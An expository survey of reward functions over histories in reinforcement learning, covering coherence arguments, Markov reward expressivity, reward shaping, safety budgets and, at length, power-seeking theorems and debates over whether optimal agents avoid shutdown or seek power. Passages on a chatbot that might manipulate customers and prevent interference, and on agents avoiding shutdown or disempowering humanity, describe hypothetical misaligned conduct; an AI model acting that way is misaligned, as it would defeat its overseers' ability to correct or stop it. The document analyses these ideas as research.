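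The new method's results also fluctuated more on some tasks, especially navigation, because returns from complete episodes are noisy. The usual remedy is to train a second model, a critic, to estimate Q-values. But in a non-Markov environment Q-values depend on the whole history, and Kar and colleagues note that nobody knows how to estimate them efficiently.

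## Rewards and preferences defined over whole histories

The results so far concern how well an agent can pursue a given reward. Researchers also reason in the opposite direction, from an agent's behaviour to a reward or utility function that would explain it. Such a function always exists if it may depend on the whole history.

### A reward for every policy

The construction that made any given policy on the lock the only best one works in every environment. For a deterministic policy π that takes action π(h) after history h, the reward is

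R(h, a) = 1 if a = π(h), and 0 otherwise.

An agent that follows π receives a reward of 1 at every step, for a return of 1/(1 − γ), the most possible when rewards are 0 or 1. Any other action loses that step's reward but doesn't reduce the later rewards available, because the agent can go back to following π. So after every history, π's action has a Q-value of 1/(1 − γ) and every other action has a Q-value of at most γ/(1 − γ), which is 1 less. π is therefore the only policy that is optimal after every history.

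This works equally well for a policy that opens the lock, one that always presses right, and one chosen by tossing a coin for each of the 1,023 histories. Knowing that an agent maximises some reward over histories therefore tells us nothing about what it will do. The claim does rule out policies when the reward has to treat some histories alike. If the reward depends only on the lock's level, the press count and the button, only about one deterministic policy in 10²⁹¹ can be uniquely optimal for such a reward.

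A random policy can't be the only optimal one under ordinary rewards. But some algorithms add an entropy bonus, minus the logarithm of the probability with which the agent took its action. If a policy π gives every action some probability, then π is the best policy under this bonus and the reward log π(a | h). *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (2026) derives entropy bonuses from standard axioms of rational preference by applying them only to chance in the environment, not to the agent's own random choices.

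### Coherence arguments

Coherence arguments are meant to show that a sufficiently capable agent must maximise the average of some utility function, which assigns a number to each outcome. *There are no coherence theorems* (2023) disputes these arguments and sets out their usual form. Theorems supposedly show that an agent whose behaviour doesn't fit any utility function is liable to choose a strategy worse than another available one. The next premise is that capable agents won't choose such strategies, and the conclusion is that their behaviour will fit a utility function. Authors often also conclude that these agents will be goal-directed and potentially dangerous.

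The standard example is an agent with circular preferences. Richard Ngo (2019), in *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept*, describes one that pays $50 to travel from San Francisco to San Jose, $50 to go on to Berkeley, and $50 to return to San Francisco, so it ends up where it started with $150 less. No utility function over cities can explain this, because each city would have to be worth more than the one before. A utility function over whole journeys can, because the agent may simply prefer to travel in a circle.

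In *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*, Rohin Shah (2018) uses the matching reward to show that an explanation of this kind is always available. A robot that constantly twitches maximises a utility function that rewards each twitch, and there is no particular way to exploit it. Shah accepts that people may well build capable AI systems that have goals, but this is an empirical claim about people that the theorems don't imply.

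Shah also expects an agent with an explicitly represented utility function to be goal-directed most of the time, because such a function has to be relatively simple. The reward that matches an arbitrary policy isn't simple, since writing it down takes 1,023 bits for a ten-press lock and about 10³⁰ bits for a hundred-press one.

Ngo considers it too strict to respond by allowing only snapshots of the world at a single moment as outcomes. That rule excludes reasonable goals such as writing a book that at least one person reads every year for a thousand years, because a snapshot need not show whether anyone read the book in an earlier year. The rule is also not strict enough, because the traveller who returns to San Francisco is older, possibly sunburnt, and remembers the trip. If such details count, the traveller never faces the same choice twice, just as an agent in an unbroken run never returns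 to the same history.

If the snapshot instead leaves out memories, an agent that visits a bad place to learn something and then comes back would look incoherent. Ngo later lost confidence in the definitions of coherence used in this argument, but still agreed with its general point.

Philosophers knew about this problem long before this exchange. In *Weighing Goods* (1991), John Broome describes Maurice, who prefers visiting Rome to mountaineering, staying at home to visiting Rome, and mountaineering to staying at home. Maurice can deny that these preferences are circular by saying that staying at home is cowardly if he has turned down mountaineering but not if he has turned down Rome, so the two are different outcomes. If every such distinction counts, nobody's preferences are ever circular. Broome therefore treats two outcomes as different only if it is rational to prefer one to the other.

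James Dreier (1996), in *Rational Preference*, warns that distinguishing outcomes this finely could make the axioms trivial, and that behaviour alone can never reveal circular preferences. Dreier suggests asking people whether they had such distinctions in mind when they chose.

Broome's rule amounts to a feature map for preferences, since it groups histories together when preferring one to another would be irrational. Someone still has to decide which preferences are irrational, because the axioms of expected utility don't determine this.

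Defenders of coherence arguments can reply that training already restricts the outcomes. A developer who trains a system to write software rewards working programs, and a system that went round in circles would score badly, even though some reward over histories would justify its behaviour. Katja Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, argues that there is still a pressure towards goal-directedness, meaning that a system consistently does whatever makes certain favoured outcomes more likely. This is plausible, but the favoured outcomes have to come from the training or from what the system already cares about. The theorems don't supply them. (The choice of outcomes also affects theorems about power-seeking.)

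### Tasks that no Markov reward expresses

Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, study which tasks can be expressed by a Markov reward, which depends only on the current state, the action and the next state. In their main setting, a task is a set of acceptable deterministic policies in a finite environment. A reward expresses the task if the acceptable policies all have the same value from the starting state and every other policy has a lower value. They prove that for some environments and tasks, no Markov reward does this. Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, restate the theorem as if every finite environment had such a task, but an environment with one state and two actions does not, because Markov rewards can express all three of its possible tasks.

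One of the inexpressible tasks is to keep moving in the same direction on a grid, whichever direction that is. Another involves two states and two actions, A and B, and requires a different action in each state. To see why no reward works, suppose the process alternates between the two states whatever the agent does, and let V(AB) be the value of taking A in the first state and B in the second. Each state contributes separately to the value, so

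V(AB) + V(BA) = V(AA) + V(BB).

If AB and BA both have the highest possible value, AA and BB must have it too. The acceptable policies, AB and BA, also can't have different values that both exceed those of AA and BB, because the values of AB and BA must add up to the same total as the values of AA and BB.

Adding the previous action to the state solves the problem. The agent can then receive a reward of 1 whenever its action differs from the previous one, as in the alternation game, so only the two acceptable ways of behaving are optimal.

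More memory has the opposite effect on another example from Abel and colleagues. There, the one acceptable policy differs from an unacceptable one only in the action it takes in a state that neither reaches, so both have the same value from the start. When the states are histories, almost all of them are out of reach for any given policy. A deterministic policy on the ten-press lock reaches ten histories and never visits the other 1,013. The matching reward makes that policy the only one that is optimal after every history, but 2¹⁰¹³ policies tie for the highest value from the start of the episode.

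Some tasks cannot be expressed with rewards, however much the agent remembers. Suppose a lender receives one application, which is equally likely to come from group X or group Y, and must approve or refuse it. The acceptable policies are to approve both groups or to refuse both. Each history contains only one applicant, so a policy's value is the average of a term for X and a term for Y, and the equation above applies again. If approving both and refusing both are optimal, so is approving only one group. The complete history records what the lender did, but not what it would have done with an applicant from the other group.

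Abel and colleagues also give algorithms that find a suitable reward or determine that none exists, in time polynomial in the size of the environment. They tested random tasks in small environments, usually with four states and three actions. Under nearly all conditions, there were some tasks that no reward could express, and the share that rewards could express fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. They prove that a task may be expressible in each of several environments even though no single reward works in all of them.

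### The conditions behind the reward hypothesis

According to Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis, all goals and purposes amount to maximising the expected sum of a numerical signal. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) work out which preferences satisfy it. They start with preferences between probability distributions over finite histories and the four axioms of von Neumann and Morgenstern. Completeness means that the agent can compare any two distributions, and transitivity rules out cyclic preferences. Independence means that mixing two options with the same third option, in the same proportion, doesn't change which is better. Continuity means that if A is better than B and B is better than C, some mixture of A and C is as good as B.

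Preferences that satisfy these axioms have a utility u(h) for each history, and the better distribution is the one with the higher average utility. A reward over histories follows immediately. At each step, pay the agent the change in utility:

r = u(h′) − u(h)

The undiscounted rewards then add up to u(hₙ) − u(h₀) after n steps, so an agent that maximises their average total also maximises average utility. Bowling and colleagues note that the hypothesis holds trivially in this form. But calculating the reward may require a complete memory of the past, which a bounded agent or observer may not have.

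For a reward that depends only on the latest observation and action, they need a fifth axiom, which they call temporal γ-indifference. If t is one step of experience, and A and B are two possible continuations, then

u(tA) − u(tB) = γ(t) [u(A) − u(B)],

where γ(t) lies between 0 and 1. An earlier experience may shrink the difference between two continuations, but can't reverse it. Bowling and colleagues prove that a suitable Markov reward, with a discount factor that may vary with the experience, exists exactly when all five axioms hold. The alternation task violates the fifth, because B is the better action after A and A is the better action after B.

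If every observation includes the complete record of the past, the fifth axiom no longer excludes anything, because no continuation can follow both A and B. The reward u(h′) − u(h) also becomes Markov, since the latest observation and action determine both histories. The other four axioms restrict preferences as much as before.

A limit on an average can violate independence, for example. Suppose a company maximises profit on condition that its average safety margin isn't negative.

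| Option | Profit | Safety margin |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 |
| B | 3 | −1 |
| C | 0 | 1 |
| Half A, half C | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Half B, half C | 1.5 | 0 |

The company has to choose A over B. But when each is mixed half and half with C, the mixture with B meets the limit and is more profitable than the mixture with A. Bowling and colleagues give a similar example. No reward over histories can reproduce such preferences in general, because the limit applies to an average over histories rather than to each history.

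Bowling and colleagues are more optimistic about an agent that dislikes variance. The agent first receives a reward of 0 or 1 with equal probability, then chooses a second reward of 0 or 1. Its score is its average total reward minus four times the variance of that total. Always choosing 1 scores 1.5 − 4 × 0.25 = 0.5. Choosing the opposite of the first reward always gives a total of 1, so it scores 1, but a policy that can't depend on the first reward can't do this. They attribute the problem to the fifth axiom and propose adding information to the state.

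This makes the best policy in the example expressible, but the preference also violates independence. The agent prefers a certain total of 1 to a certain 0, yet an even chance of 1 or 0 scores 0.5 − 1 = −0.5, which is worse than a certain 0. So a reward on the larger state can produce the right policy here without representing the agent's attitude to variance in general.

Other agents violate continuity. In *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025) identify a condition under which one numerical reward isn't enough and the agent needs two, in strict order of priority. One example is an agent that puts safety first and uses speed only to break ties. With a single reward, a small enough risk of an accident would always be worth taking for a given gain in speed. Shakerinava and colleagues also show that optimal policies for such ranked rewards keep many of the convenient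 properties of optimal policies for a single reward, whereas optimal policies under constraints on averages do not.

| Task or preference | Markov reward on a small state | Reward on the whole history |
|---|---|---|
| A different action in each of two states | Impossible | Possible, and remembering the last action is enough |
| One policy only, when others differ from it only in states it never reaches | Impossible | Impossible, and more policies tie |
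| The same decision whichever applicant arrives | Impossible | Impossible |
| Maximum profit subject to a limit on an average | Impossible in general | Impossible in general |
| Safety absolutely first, then speed | Impossible in general | Impossible in general |

### Goals that need only a little memory

Most goals that people care about depend on far less than the whole history. A reward machine is a small finite-state machine that tracks whatever the reward depends on. Adding the machine's state to the agent's state makes the reward Markov, so standard algorithms apply. *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025) uses a mining task in which, at the end, the agent earns 1 if it has collected gold and 1.1 if it has collected platinum. Ordinary reward machines can output only fixed numbers, so the paper introduces a version for noisy rewards. For Ngo's thousand-year book,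 a machine would have to track little more than how many years have passed and whether any of them passed without a reader.

*History-Dependent Recursive Preferences in Markov Decision Processes* (2026) derives the necessary memory from the preferences. It allows preferences to depend on the full history but assumes, among other things, that the decision maker always agrees with their later self. It then merges histories that the preferences treat alike. In the alternation game, this leaves one group of histories for each possible last press. For the matching reward of a policy chosen by coin tosses, few histories can be merged, so the memory is nearly as large as the history tree.

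### Moving rewards to the end of an episode

Designers often add intermediate rewards to help an agent learn, but these can change which policy is best. Suppose the ten-press lock gives a reward of 1 when it opens and then keeps accepting presses, with γ = 0.9. A designer adds a bonus of 0.2 for each correct press at level 0. Repeatedly getting the first press right and the second wrong is now worth 1.05, while opening the lock as often as possible is worth 0.90. In Abel and Ho's example, a runner who is rewarded for every improvement on the previous day's time does best by repeatedly improving and backsliding.

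Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which bonuses are safe. The designer chooses a number Φ(s), called a potential, for each state and adds

F(s, s′) = γ Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward for moving from s to s′. Over T steps, the discounted bonuses add up to γᵀ Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀), because everything in between cancels. If the potential is 0 when the episode ends, the total is −Φ(s₀) for every policy, so the best policy stays the same. Any other kind of bonus changes the best policy in some environment. A potential of 0.22 at level 1 still pays 0.2 for reaching that level, but it also charges 0.22 for leaving it, so going back and forth gains nothing.

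The theorem also holds on a history tree, but there the formula for F excludes nothing. For any bonus at all, we can set Φ to 0 at the empty history and then calculate

Φ(h′) = (F(h, h′) + Φ(h)) / γ

for each longer history in turn. In an MDP where several routes lead to the same state, this could give one state two different potentials. Each history has only one route leading to it, so the calculation never fails. What makes a bonus safe on a tree is only the requirement that the potential be 0 at the end.

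We can still move any reward to the last step under this requirement. Let G(h) be the discounted sum of the rewards along an unfinished history h of length t, and set Φ(h) = −G(h)/γᵗ. The bonus then cancels the reward at every step except the last, where the reward becomes the episode's discounted return divided by γᴴ⁻¹, with H the length of the episode. In a ten-press episode, the 0.2 reward for a correct first press becomes 0.2/0.9⁹, or about 0.52, after the tenth press. Two reward functions on the tree are therefore equivalent whenever they give the same discounted return for every complete episode.

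With levels and press counts as states, the designer can't move the first-press bonus to the end. An agent at level 3 after nine presses may or may not have got the first press right, and the last reward can't depend on whether it did. These states have 110 rewards, and the designer can adjust 54 potentials without changing the best policy or its value. The tree of histories has 2,046 rewards and 1,022 adjustable potentials, so many more reward functions are equivalent.

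A run that never ends has no last step to receive the moved rewards, so the same potential would cancel every reward and make every policy optimal. The theorem rules this out only if Φ is bounded, and here Φ can grow like γ⁻ᵗ, as the false solutions to the Bellman equation do.

Equivalent rewards can also differ greatly in how well an agent learns from them. Abel and colleagues distinguish the reward's role in defining a task from its role as "bread crumbs" for the learner, and the shaping theorem concerns only the task definition. In a hundred-press episode with γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 for the first press must grow to about 34,000 to keep the same discounted value when it is moved to the last press. Q-learning that starts from a table of zeros would then need at least a hundred episodes, instead of one, to change the entry for the first press from zero.

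## Power-seeking theorems under different choices of state

A reward over histories can make any policy optimal, but most such rewards might still favour the same kinds of action. Instrumental convergence is the idea that agents with very different goals will find the same things useful, such as staying switched on or keeping their options open. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) turns part of this idea into theorems about finite MDPs. The theorems count how many reward functions favour an action, and that count depends on which situations the model treats as separate states.

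### Counting rewards

A robot stands at a door and can go left or right. Going left switches it off for good. Going right takes it into room A, where left keeps it in place and right takes it to room B, which it can't leave. The robot can end up in three states: off, A or B. There are six ways to assign rewards of 3, 2 and 1 per step to these states, one to each. If only the long-run average reward matters, the robot should switch itself off in the two cases where "off" gives 3 and go right in the other four.

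Part of this result follows without listing the cases. Whenever an assignment makes switching off best, swapping the rewards of "off" and room A makes going through the door best. Different assignments remain different after the swap, so at least as many assignments favour the door as favour switching off.

Turner and colleagues generalise this argument using visit distributions, which give the discounted number of times a policy visits each state. Suppose that swapping some pairs of states turns every visit distribution available after action a′ into one available after action a. Suppose also that the agent can reach the states that follow a or a′ only by taking one of those actions now (or an action with the same effect). Then for every discount factor and every reward function, at least as many permuted versions of the reward make a optimal and a′ not optimal as make a′ optimal and a not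 optimal. If a offers further options that are uniquely best for some reward, the statement is false with a and a′ exchanged.

"At least as many" allows a tie. If "off" gives 2, A gives 1 and B gives 3, going through the door is worth the delay only if γ is above 1/2. For smaller γ, three reward assignments favour the door and three favour "off". A corollary applies to agents that maximise average reward. If there are at least two states where such an agent could stay forever, then for each of them, at least as many permuted rewards make it optimal to end up somewhere else as make it optimal to end up there.

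The paper measures a state's power by averaging its optimal value over a distribution of reward functions, leaving out the reward of the state itself:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) E[V(s) − R(s)]

If rewards are drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, "off" has a power of 1/2. As γ approaches 1, room A's power approaches 2/3, the average of the larger of two such rewards.

Optimal policies don't always seek power in this sense. On the podcast AXRP, Alexander Turner describes an agent that can teleport to every place on Earth except one and could spend a step upgrading its teleporter to reach that one too. The upgrade increases its power but wastes time if its destination is anywhere else. In a small example from the paper, one action leads to a state with power 3/4 and another to a state with power 2/3, yet the second is optimal twice as often.

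### The blog that nobody reads

A forum commenter called ofer objected that power depends on arbitrary choices about the state. Suppose a student describes every action in a blog that nobody reads, and the modeller includes the blog in the state. The state graph then unrolls into a tree, like that of a history MDP, in which each state has the same number of successors, so every state has equal power. (In a tree of finite depth, this is true only of states at the same depth, and the theorems cover only finite MDPs.)

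For the robot, the effect depends on whether the blog continues after the robot switches off, even though the door and the rooms stay the same. Suppose the robot makes ten choices. If it writes the blog itself, the entries stop when it switches off, so going left first, which switches it off, leads to one final state, while going right leads to 512. Switching off at once is then best for only one in 513 assignments of distinct rewards, compared with one in three before. If a separate device records every choice, including those that have no effect because the robot is off, each first choice leads to 512 final states, and switching off at once is best for half the assignments.

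ofer accepted that the tree is not regular if the agent can lose its influence over the state. A blog that ends with its author therefore doesn't undermine the results about shutdown, but a device that keeps recording does.

Turner once shared ofer's view but rejects it in the post *MDP models are determined by the agent architecture and the environmental dynamics*. A trained policy receives an encoded state and returns an encoded action. Once developers have chosen both encodings, the environment's dynamics determine the MDP. In Pac-Man, being eaten leads to one terminal state, while staying alive leads to a great many, so most rewards favour staying alive. If being eaten led to "5 googolplex" states, optimal policies would tend to die at once, but anyone can check, without running an agent, that the encoding does not distinguish that many.

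Such a check can also contradict the expected result. In the Pac-Man example from the 2019 paper, the "game over" state shows the final configuration of the board, so the game has many possible end states. Daniel Filan, the host of AXRP, asked what would happen if every game ended on the same screen. Turner answered that agents maximising average reward would not necessarily tend to stay alive.

In a reply to Turner's post, Adam Shimi wrote that the subjective choice then lies in the interface between agent and environment. If Pac-Man had only three states, "start", "eaten" and "live happily ever after", avoiding the ghost would no longer count as seeking power. Shimi suggested that developers want good performance, which rules out such a crude model, and simplicity, which rules out the blog. The reasonable models in between would probably lead to the same conclusions about power.

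Turner would predict how future agents will behave by considering each encoding they might have, together with the rewards people might give them, and did not claim that one encoding was correct. The two positions are compatible. The state of an existing system is a fact about its software, and claims about extra states can be tested. If nobody has built the system yet, its state is still a design choice, and the theorem may give a different answer for each design.

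### A chatbot that nobody can interrupt

The longest exchange in the comments on *MDP models are determined by the agent architecture and the environmental dynamics* concerns a sales chatbot whose state is all the text it and the customer have written. ofer pointed out that if the text includes messages sent after the customer closes the browser window, power is the same in every state. Turner agreed and saw no problem, because most rewards over texts don't favour any particular kind of message. ofer thought a sufficiently capable chatbot might still manipulate the customer, gain control over resources and stop anyone from interfering.

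Turner took the state to be the text alone, while ofer imagined a state that gives the location of every atom in an Earth-like world where the chatbot's text appears by magic. Later, ofer took the blame for the misunderstanding.

Enlarging the state to include banks and customers doesn't necessarily change the tree. If each sequence of messages leaves the atoms in a different arrangement, every message still has the same number of possible successors. Turner argued that nothing in such a world could increase or reduce the agent's ability to output text, so most rewards would still favour no particular message. But ofer replied that the chatbot's reward would be the customer's payments, not a random function of atoms. In ofer's view, we should weight rewards by how likely anyone is to build an agent that pursues them, and adding a device that only records actions shouldn't make instrumental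 convergence disappear.

Turner's response resolves most of this dispute. If someone chose a distribution of rewards before adding the recorder, those rewards do not depend on the record, so they make the same actions optimal in the enlarged model as before. For the robot, assignments that depend only on where it ends up still favour the door by four to two, even though the assignments over all recorded states split evenly. Turner still expects instrumental convergence in practice because people give agents structured goals. But that structure is an extra assumption. The theorem permutes rewards freely among the states, and in the enlarged model nearly all the permuted rewards depend on the record.

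ofer also argued that the recorder need not be a special device. A security camera could do the same job, and so could any deterministic environment whose past can be worked out from its present, unless two actions have exactly the same effect. Turner replied that a camera no longer captures an agent's choices once the agent is dead. This is a good answer as far as shutdown is concerned, because a machine that is off normally makes no choices to record. It doesn't help with choices between two ways of staying on, where a complete record can make both branches of the tree equally large.

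### Flipping pixels

Turner also worked out how the strength of the tendency varies with what an objective can depend on. In a small version of the example, a screen shows four black pixels, and the agent flips one at each of ten steps. If the agent flips pixel 1 at the first step, it "dies", and the picture never changes again whatever the agent chooses. The table counts all the ways of permuting an objective's values, assuming that each possible outcome has a different value.

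| What the objective depends on | Outcomes after dying | Outcomes after surviving | How often dying is best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence of pictures | 1 | 786,432 | 1 in 786,433 |
| Final state | 1 | 8 | 1 in 9 |
| Sequence of pictures and actions | 262,144 | 786,432 | 1 in 4 |

If the agent survives the first step, it has four choices at each of the nine remaining steps, and each choice produces a different next picture. Each of the three safe first flips can therefore lead to any of 4⁹ = 262,144 sequences of pictures. Dying leads to only one, so survival is optimal for almost every utility function over observation histories.

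The second row treats the environment as an MDP whose state is the picture, the time, and whether the agent is alive. The final state lasts forever and the agent maximises average reward, so only the final state counts. Four pixels can form 16 pictures, but ten flips always leave an even number of white pixels, so a surviving agent can reach only eight of them, and dying is best for 1 in 9 reward functions. (Turner counts all 16, which would make it 1 in 17.) The tendency for survival to be optimal is much weaker than for sequences and doesn't grow with the episode's length. With 50 steps, dying is still best for 1 in 9 reward functions, but for only about 1 in 10³⁰ utility functions over sequences of pictures.

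In the third row, the objective can also depend on the agent's own choices, including those it makes after death. Each first flip then leads to 262,144 outcomes, so flipping pixel 1 is best exactly as often as flipping any other pixel. Surviving is best three times out of four only because three of the four flips allow it. Turner likewise says in the AXRP interview that, without further assumptions, there is no instrumental convergence when an agent grades its actions rather than their results.

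Adding past pictures to the state thus strengthens the tendency, but adding past actions as well removes it. The state in a history MDP includes both, so in this environment dying is no worse for most rewards than any other first action.

Turner notes that a utility function over actions and observations can count as one over observations alone if each observation includes the agent's previous action. Suppose the screen also shows that action. A dead agent then sees each action it takes displayed beside an unchanging picture, so dying leads to 262,144 observation histories instead of one. Dying is now best for 1 in 4 utility functions over observation histories, up from 1 in 786,433, although the picture itself behaves as before.

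This is consistent with the theorem, because the options after dying and after flipping pixel 2 now match in both directions, so neither action can be optimal for more permuted utility functions than the other. The result depends on how much the observations reflect a dead agent's choices. If the screen shows only whether the last choice was pixel 1, dying leads to 2⁹ = 512 histories and is best for 1 in 1,537 utility functions. Assuming utility over observation histories is therefore not enough to predict a strong tendency unless one also specifies what the agent observes.

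### Dreamland

In *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) uses the counting argument to obtain the opposite prediction. He replaces the single "off" state with "Dreamland", a network of states that the agent can move between but never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that most permuted rewards favour entering it at least as much as the alternatives. If its states are harmless processes such as counting sheep, developers could make an agent safe by adding Dreamland to its options.

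Defenders of the theorem could accept this conclusion, but then the danger would be easy to avoid. Or they could say that a sophisticated agent would recognise the states in Dreamland as nearly identical and value them alike. In that case the number of states would no longer matter, and they couldn't argue that agents avoid shutdown because it is only one state.

For the robot, replacing "off" with five dream states makes dreaming best in five-sevenths of reward assignments. If all five must have the same reward, the share falls to one-third. Turner's Pac-Man reply already accepts the higher figure when the encoding and rewards really distinguish the states. Thorstad adds that developers could deliberately build such an encoding. But it would be a poor safety measure, because a chatbot rewarded for sales gains nothing by dreaming, however many dream states it has. Adding dream states works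 only if rewards are distributed as if by random permutation, and the theorem's prediction that agents will avoid shutdown relies on the same doubtful assumption.

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that permutations of an agent's values are relevant only if training could easily have produced them. An agent that values shutdown at 3 and everything else at 2 or less will shut itself down, whatever the permuted values would favour. Thorstad compares this agent to someone who would rather help an old woman across the street than rob her. Swapping the two values would make this person a robber, but it isn't just luck that they aren't one.

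Turner and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that some permuted rewards may be more likely than others, and elsewhere that designers usually try to specify a good reward function. They add that it may still be hard to find one that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking. This is a reasonable worry about training, but the count of permutations provides no evidence about how hard such a function is to find.

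Thorstad also distinguishes avoiding shutdown from permanently disempowering humanity. The 2019 paper proves results about avoiding shutdown but only conjectures that optimal policies tend to accumulate resources at other agents' expense. The philosopher Dmitri Gallow studied agents with randomly chosen desires, without using this MDP model. According to Thorstad's 2024 paper, Gallow finds that such agents favour preserving their options, keeping their current goals and leaving less to chance. But Gallow argues that disempowering humans might reduce an agent's options, because the agent would have fewer others to interact with.

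### Outcomes instead of states

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) partly defends instrumental convergence, using decision trees with a utility function over their final outcomes. The utility function is drawn at random from a distribution that treats all outcomes alike, rules out no utility function, and almost never makes the agent indifferent to everything. An agent has more power if it can bring about a wider range of lotteries, which are probability distributions over outcomes. Tarsney proves that if action a leaves open every lottery that b does and some others, an agent with a random utility function is more likely to choose a than b.

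Tarsney applies this to survival by supposing that a surviving agent could do nothing and so bring about whatever would have happened had it been destroyed. This requires outcomes that don't distinguish an idle agent from a destroyed one. If the outcomes are complete histories of actions and observations, different first actions have no outcomes in common, so neither can keep open all the outcomes that the other does. Tarsney also gives a version that allows outcomes to be relabelled, which does apply to such histories, but in a regular tree it ranks all first actions equally.

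Even when everyone agrees on the outcomes, power can't always rank an agent's options. This example adapts Tarsney's proof to four outcomes. One option lets the agent rule out any one outcome and gives the other three equal chances. The other lets it raise any one outcome's probability to 1/2, leaving 1/6 for each of the rest. An agent that is content with any of three outcomes prefers the first option, which satisfies it for certain instead of with probability 5/6. An agent that wants only one outcome prefers the second, which gives it a chance of 1/2 instead of 1/3. Without information about goals, we can't say which option a random agent is more likely to choose.

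Tarsney concludes that instrumental convergence is most useful for predicting what agents do when they have a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near-certainty. Tarsney adds that absolute power may be impossible if we distinguish outcomes finely enough.

Tarsney also considers agents that care about their own actions and might, for example, dislike seeking power. Such a dislike seems no likelier than a liking, so these agents might still choose power more often than not. The third row of the pixel table appears to conflict with this because it lets the value of every combination of pictures and actions vary freely. If an agent instead values the pictures in themselves and has a separate, mild liking or dislike for each first flip, it will still usually prefer survival.

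*The Veto Variable* (2026), a reply to Gallow, avoids random goals. It treats human override as a loss to the agent and derives the direction of the incentive from premises about persistence. It concedes that a direction without a magnitude gives "an incentive, not a prediction". Its premises must also exclude some goals, such as wanting to be switched off.

### What the theorem supports once the state is declared

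To use the theorem, we have to specify the environment, how states and actions are encoded, and which distinctions rewards may depend on. If the required symmetry holds, the theorem's conclusion about optimal policies is true. If the pixel agent's reward depends only on the final state and we have no idea which state it favours, we should put the chance that dying is best at 1 in 9. If the reward can also depend on every action, including those made after death, the chance is 1 in 4, which gives us no reason to expect the agent to avoid dying more than any other flip.

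Neither figure is a forecast for a trained system. Turner and colleagues caution that many real tasks are partially observable, that learned policies are rarely optimal, and that their results don't prove that superintelligent agents will seek power. The choice of state determines which rewards are counted but not how likely each one is, so a forecast would also require knowing which rewards developers are likely to choose and what goals an agent learns from them.

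## Safety constraints enforced by adding variables to the state

In the power-seeking examples, adding a record to the state could remove a theorem's prediction without changing anything in the world. Adding a variable can also help an agent follow a safety constraint. A rule such as "no more than three risky actions in total" depends on past actions, so an agent that sees only its present situation can't tell whether one more risky action would break it. If the state also includes the number of risky actions still allowed, the rule becomes a condition on the present state.

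### A budget of three units

A courier robot makes ten deliveries, and each parcel is equally likely to be ordinary or urgent. The robot can take a slow road, which earns nothing, or a shortcut across a railway line, which earns 1 for an ordinary parcel and 3 for an urgent one. Each shortcut uses one unit of a safety budget that starts at 3 and must never fall below 0.

Let V(n, z) be the highest average reward with n deliveries and z units left. If the next parcel is ordinary, the robot compares 1 + V(n − 1, z − 1) for the shortcut with V(n − 1, z) for the road. With two deliveries and one unit left, the shortcut gives 1 and the road gives 2, so the robot should take the road. With two deliveries and two units left, the shortcut gives 3 and the road still gives 2, so it should take the shortcut. In general, the best policy takes the shortcut for every urgent parcel while the budget lasts,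 and for an ordinary one only if there are at least as many units as deliveries left.

| What the robot's choice depends on | Situations | Average reward | Chance of more than three shortcuts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parcel and delivery number | 20 | 6 | 0 |
| Parcel, delivery number and remaining budget | 80 | 8.87 | 0 |
| Whole history | 699,050 | 8.87 | 0 |
| Parcel only, with a limit of three shortcuts on average | 2 | 9 | 35% |

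If its state doesn't include the remaining budget, the robot has to pick three deliveries in advance and take the shortcut on those, whatever the parcels turn out to be. The whole history contains the remaining budget, but nothing else in it helps.

The last row shows a constrained MDP, the standard model in this field, which maximises average reward subject to limits on average costs. The robot takes the shortcut for 60% of urgent parcels, chosen at random. This policy requires no memory, but the robot takes more than three shortcuts in about a third of its runs.

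### Constraints that must hold with certainty

Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022), in *Sauté RL*, turn the remaining budget into a general construction. If action a in state s has a safety cost l(s, a) ≥ 0, and γₗ is the discount factor for safety costs, the remaining budget z becomes

z′ = (z − l(s, a)) / γₗ

Dividing by γₗ keeps the update rule the same at every step. The cost is the ordinary task cost while z is at least 0, and infinite once z is negative. A policy with a finite average cost must therefore stay within the budget with probability 1. So if the best policy for the enlarged MDP has a finite average cost, it is also the best of all policies that stay within the budget with probability 1.

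The finite-cost condition is essential. Suppose the slow road also had a 1% chance of using up a unit. Even a robot that never took the shortcut would then have about a 2 in a million chance of overspending, so every policy would have infinite cost and all of them would be equally good.

Learning algorithms can't use infinite costs, so Sootla and colleagues replace the infinite cost with a large number n. For each n, they prove under mild continuity conditions that the Bellman equation holds and that the best policy needs only s and z as inputs. As n grows, the optimal values approach those of the infinite-cost problem. But for any fixed n, a small enough risk of overspending can still be worth taking. If overspending incurs a single cost of 200, a risk below 1 in 200 is worth taking for a gain of 1.

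In tests on balancing a double pendulum, raising n from 0 to 100 reduced the number of runs with unusually high safety costs. Values of 10,000 and above produced new high-cost runs, which Sootla and colleagues attribute to numerical problems. When they removed z from the state but kept the penalty, the agent left much of its budget unused and did worse at the task, like the robot in the first row of the table. They also say that the method doesn't prevent violations during training.

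An agent with some safety budget left may still be unable to avoid exceeding it later. For example, a robot with one unit left can't get home within budget if every route uses two. *Beyond Hard Constraints* (2026) therefore restricts the agent to feasible pairs of state and budget, where at least one admissible action always remains.

### Constraints on long-run averages

*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) considers an agent that patrols three places. From place 0 it must go to place 1 or place 2, and from either of those it can stay or return to 0. It must spend at least a third of its time at each of places 1 and 2, and as much of the rest as possible at place 0. Choosing between the two available moves by coin toss at every step achieves this exactly.

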